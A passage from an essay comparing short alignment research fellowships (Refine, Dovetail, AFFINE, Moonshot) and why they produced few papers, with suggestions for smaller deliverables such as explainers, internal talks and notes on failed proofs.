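|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 3 months, full-time | 5 | Regular blog post days | About 25 posts; no radically new agenda |
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | About 250 hours over 3 months | 4 | No paper; encouraged explainers | 4 explainers, 2 small results, 2 opinion posts |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 1 month, residential | 30 | No output | Talks and discussions; no papers reported |
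| Moonshot, 2025 | 50 hours planned | About 15 | Weekly milestones, a summary and a poster | No research reported |

None of these four programs produced a paper by its closing date. Only Moonshot had strict requirements, so a lack of them can't be the whole reason. All four programs were short, took on unusually hard problems and included people new to the subject. Any of these could keep someone from finishing a paper, and together they probably would.

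More time seems to have helped at Dovetail. Two members of a group that had no papers after three months had written one a year later, on much the same subject. The MATS extension, with few program deadlines and more publications, also suggests that time helps. But the two Dovetail members had also gained a year's experience, and Harwood was helping to lead the group by then, so extra time alone might not do as much for a beginner.

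The research topic also matters, although "theory" is too broad a category. Cifuentes could start with a precise theorem and ask which of its assumptions were necessary, while Refine's participants had to come up with a question and convince others that it was important. A three-month deadline is reasonable for a project like Cifuentes's but close to arbitrary for the kind Refine's participants took on.

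The effect of experience is the hardest to isolate. Two of Refine's five participants already knew alignment research well, two had thought about it a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it. None met Shimi's target. This might mean that experience doesn't help much with finding a new agenda, or that three months was too short even for the experienced participants, but five people are too few to tell which.

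Some evidence suggests that minimal requirements changed what people produced. Refine's participants posted regularly when they had a day for it, and Dovetail's wrote explainers when Altair encouraged them to. But nobody had to give up an ambitious idea to write a blog post. These small requirements may have had some of the benefits of a deadline without making participants choose projects that were sure to succeed.

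### Smaller things to hand in

An explainer is a good early deliverable because a new fellow has to read the background material anyway. Altair values explainers partly because writing one shows fellows where their understanding stops, so they can decide whether to learn more. Explainers are also useful to other people, since a lot of research is badly explained. But a good one takes a long time to write, and Altair admits that this may leave less time for new results. A fellow with 250 hours probably has time for one, as long as it covers ideas the project will use.

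Internal talks take less time and can happen before there is anything to publish. Altair wished the first Dovetail fellows had presented their projects to each other a few weeks in. The weekly check-ins were too brief for everyone to follow each other's work. During a 20-minute talk in week 3, two fellows could have realized that they needed the same definition, or a third could have pointed out that somebody had already proved the result.

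A regular writing day requires more of fellows, because they have to write up their ideas so that strangers can criticize them. Refine's version required an attempt rather than a finished argument, and some attempts that didn't become posts still led to useful research. The risk is that fellows will choose ideas they can write up in a day. A program could reduce this risk by letting them post an update on the same difficult problem each time, even if only to say they are still stuck.

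Written notes on failed attempts would suit theoretical work particularly well. Cifuentes's theorem, for example, requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate on each goal. If exactly half were enough, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin. It would win half the time whatever the true probability was, so it would always meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing about that probability. A fellow who tried to prove the theorem without this condition would fail, but could explain why in a paragraph and save the next person from repeating the attempt.

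Such a note needs only a page to describe what the fellow tried, where it failed, and what they would try next. Accepting it as a finished deliverable would make a risky project, like the one compared with a safe project earlier, less of a gamble for the fellow. Some fellows might write "this didn't work" after a halfhearted attempt, but a mentor who has followed the project should be able to tell, especially if the fellow has to say exactly which step failed.
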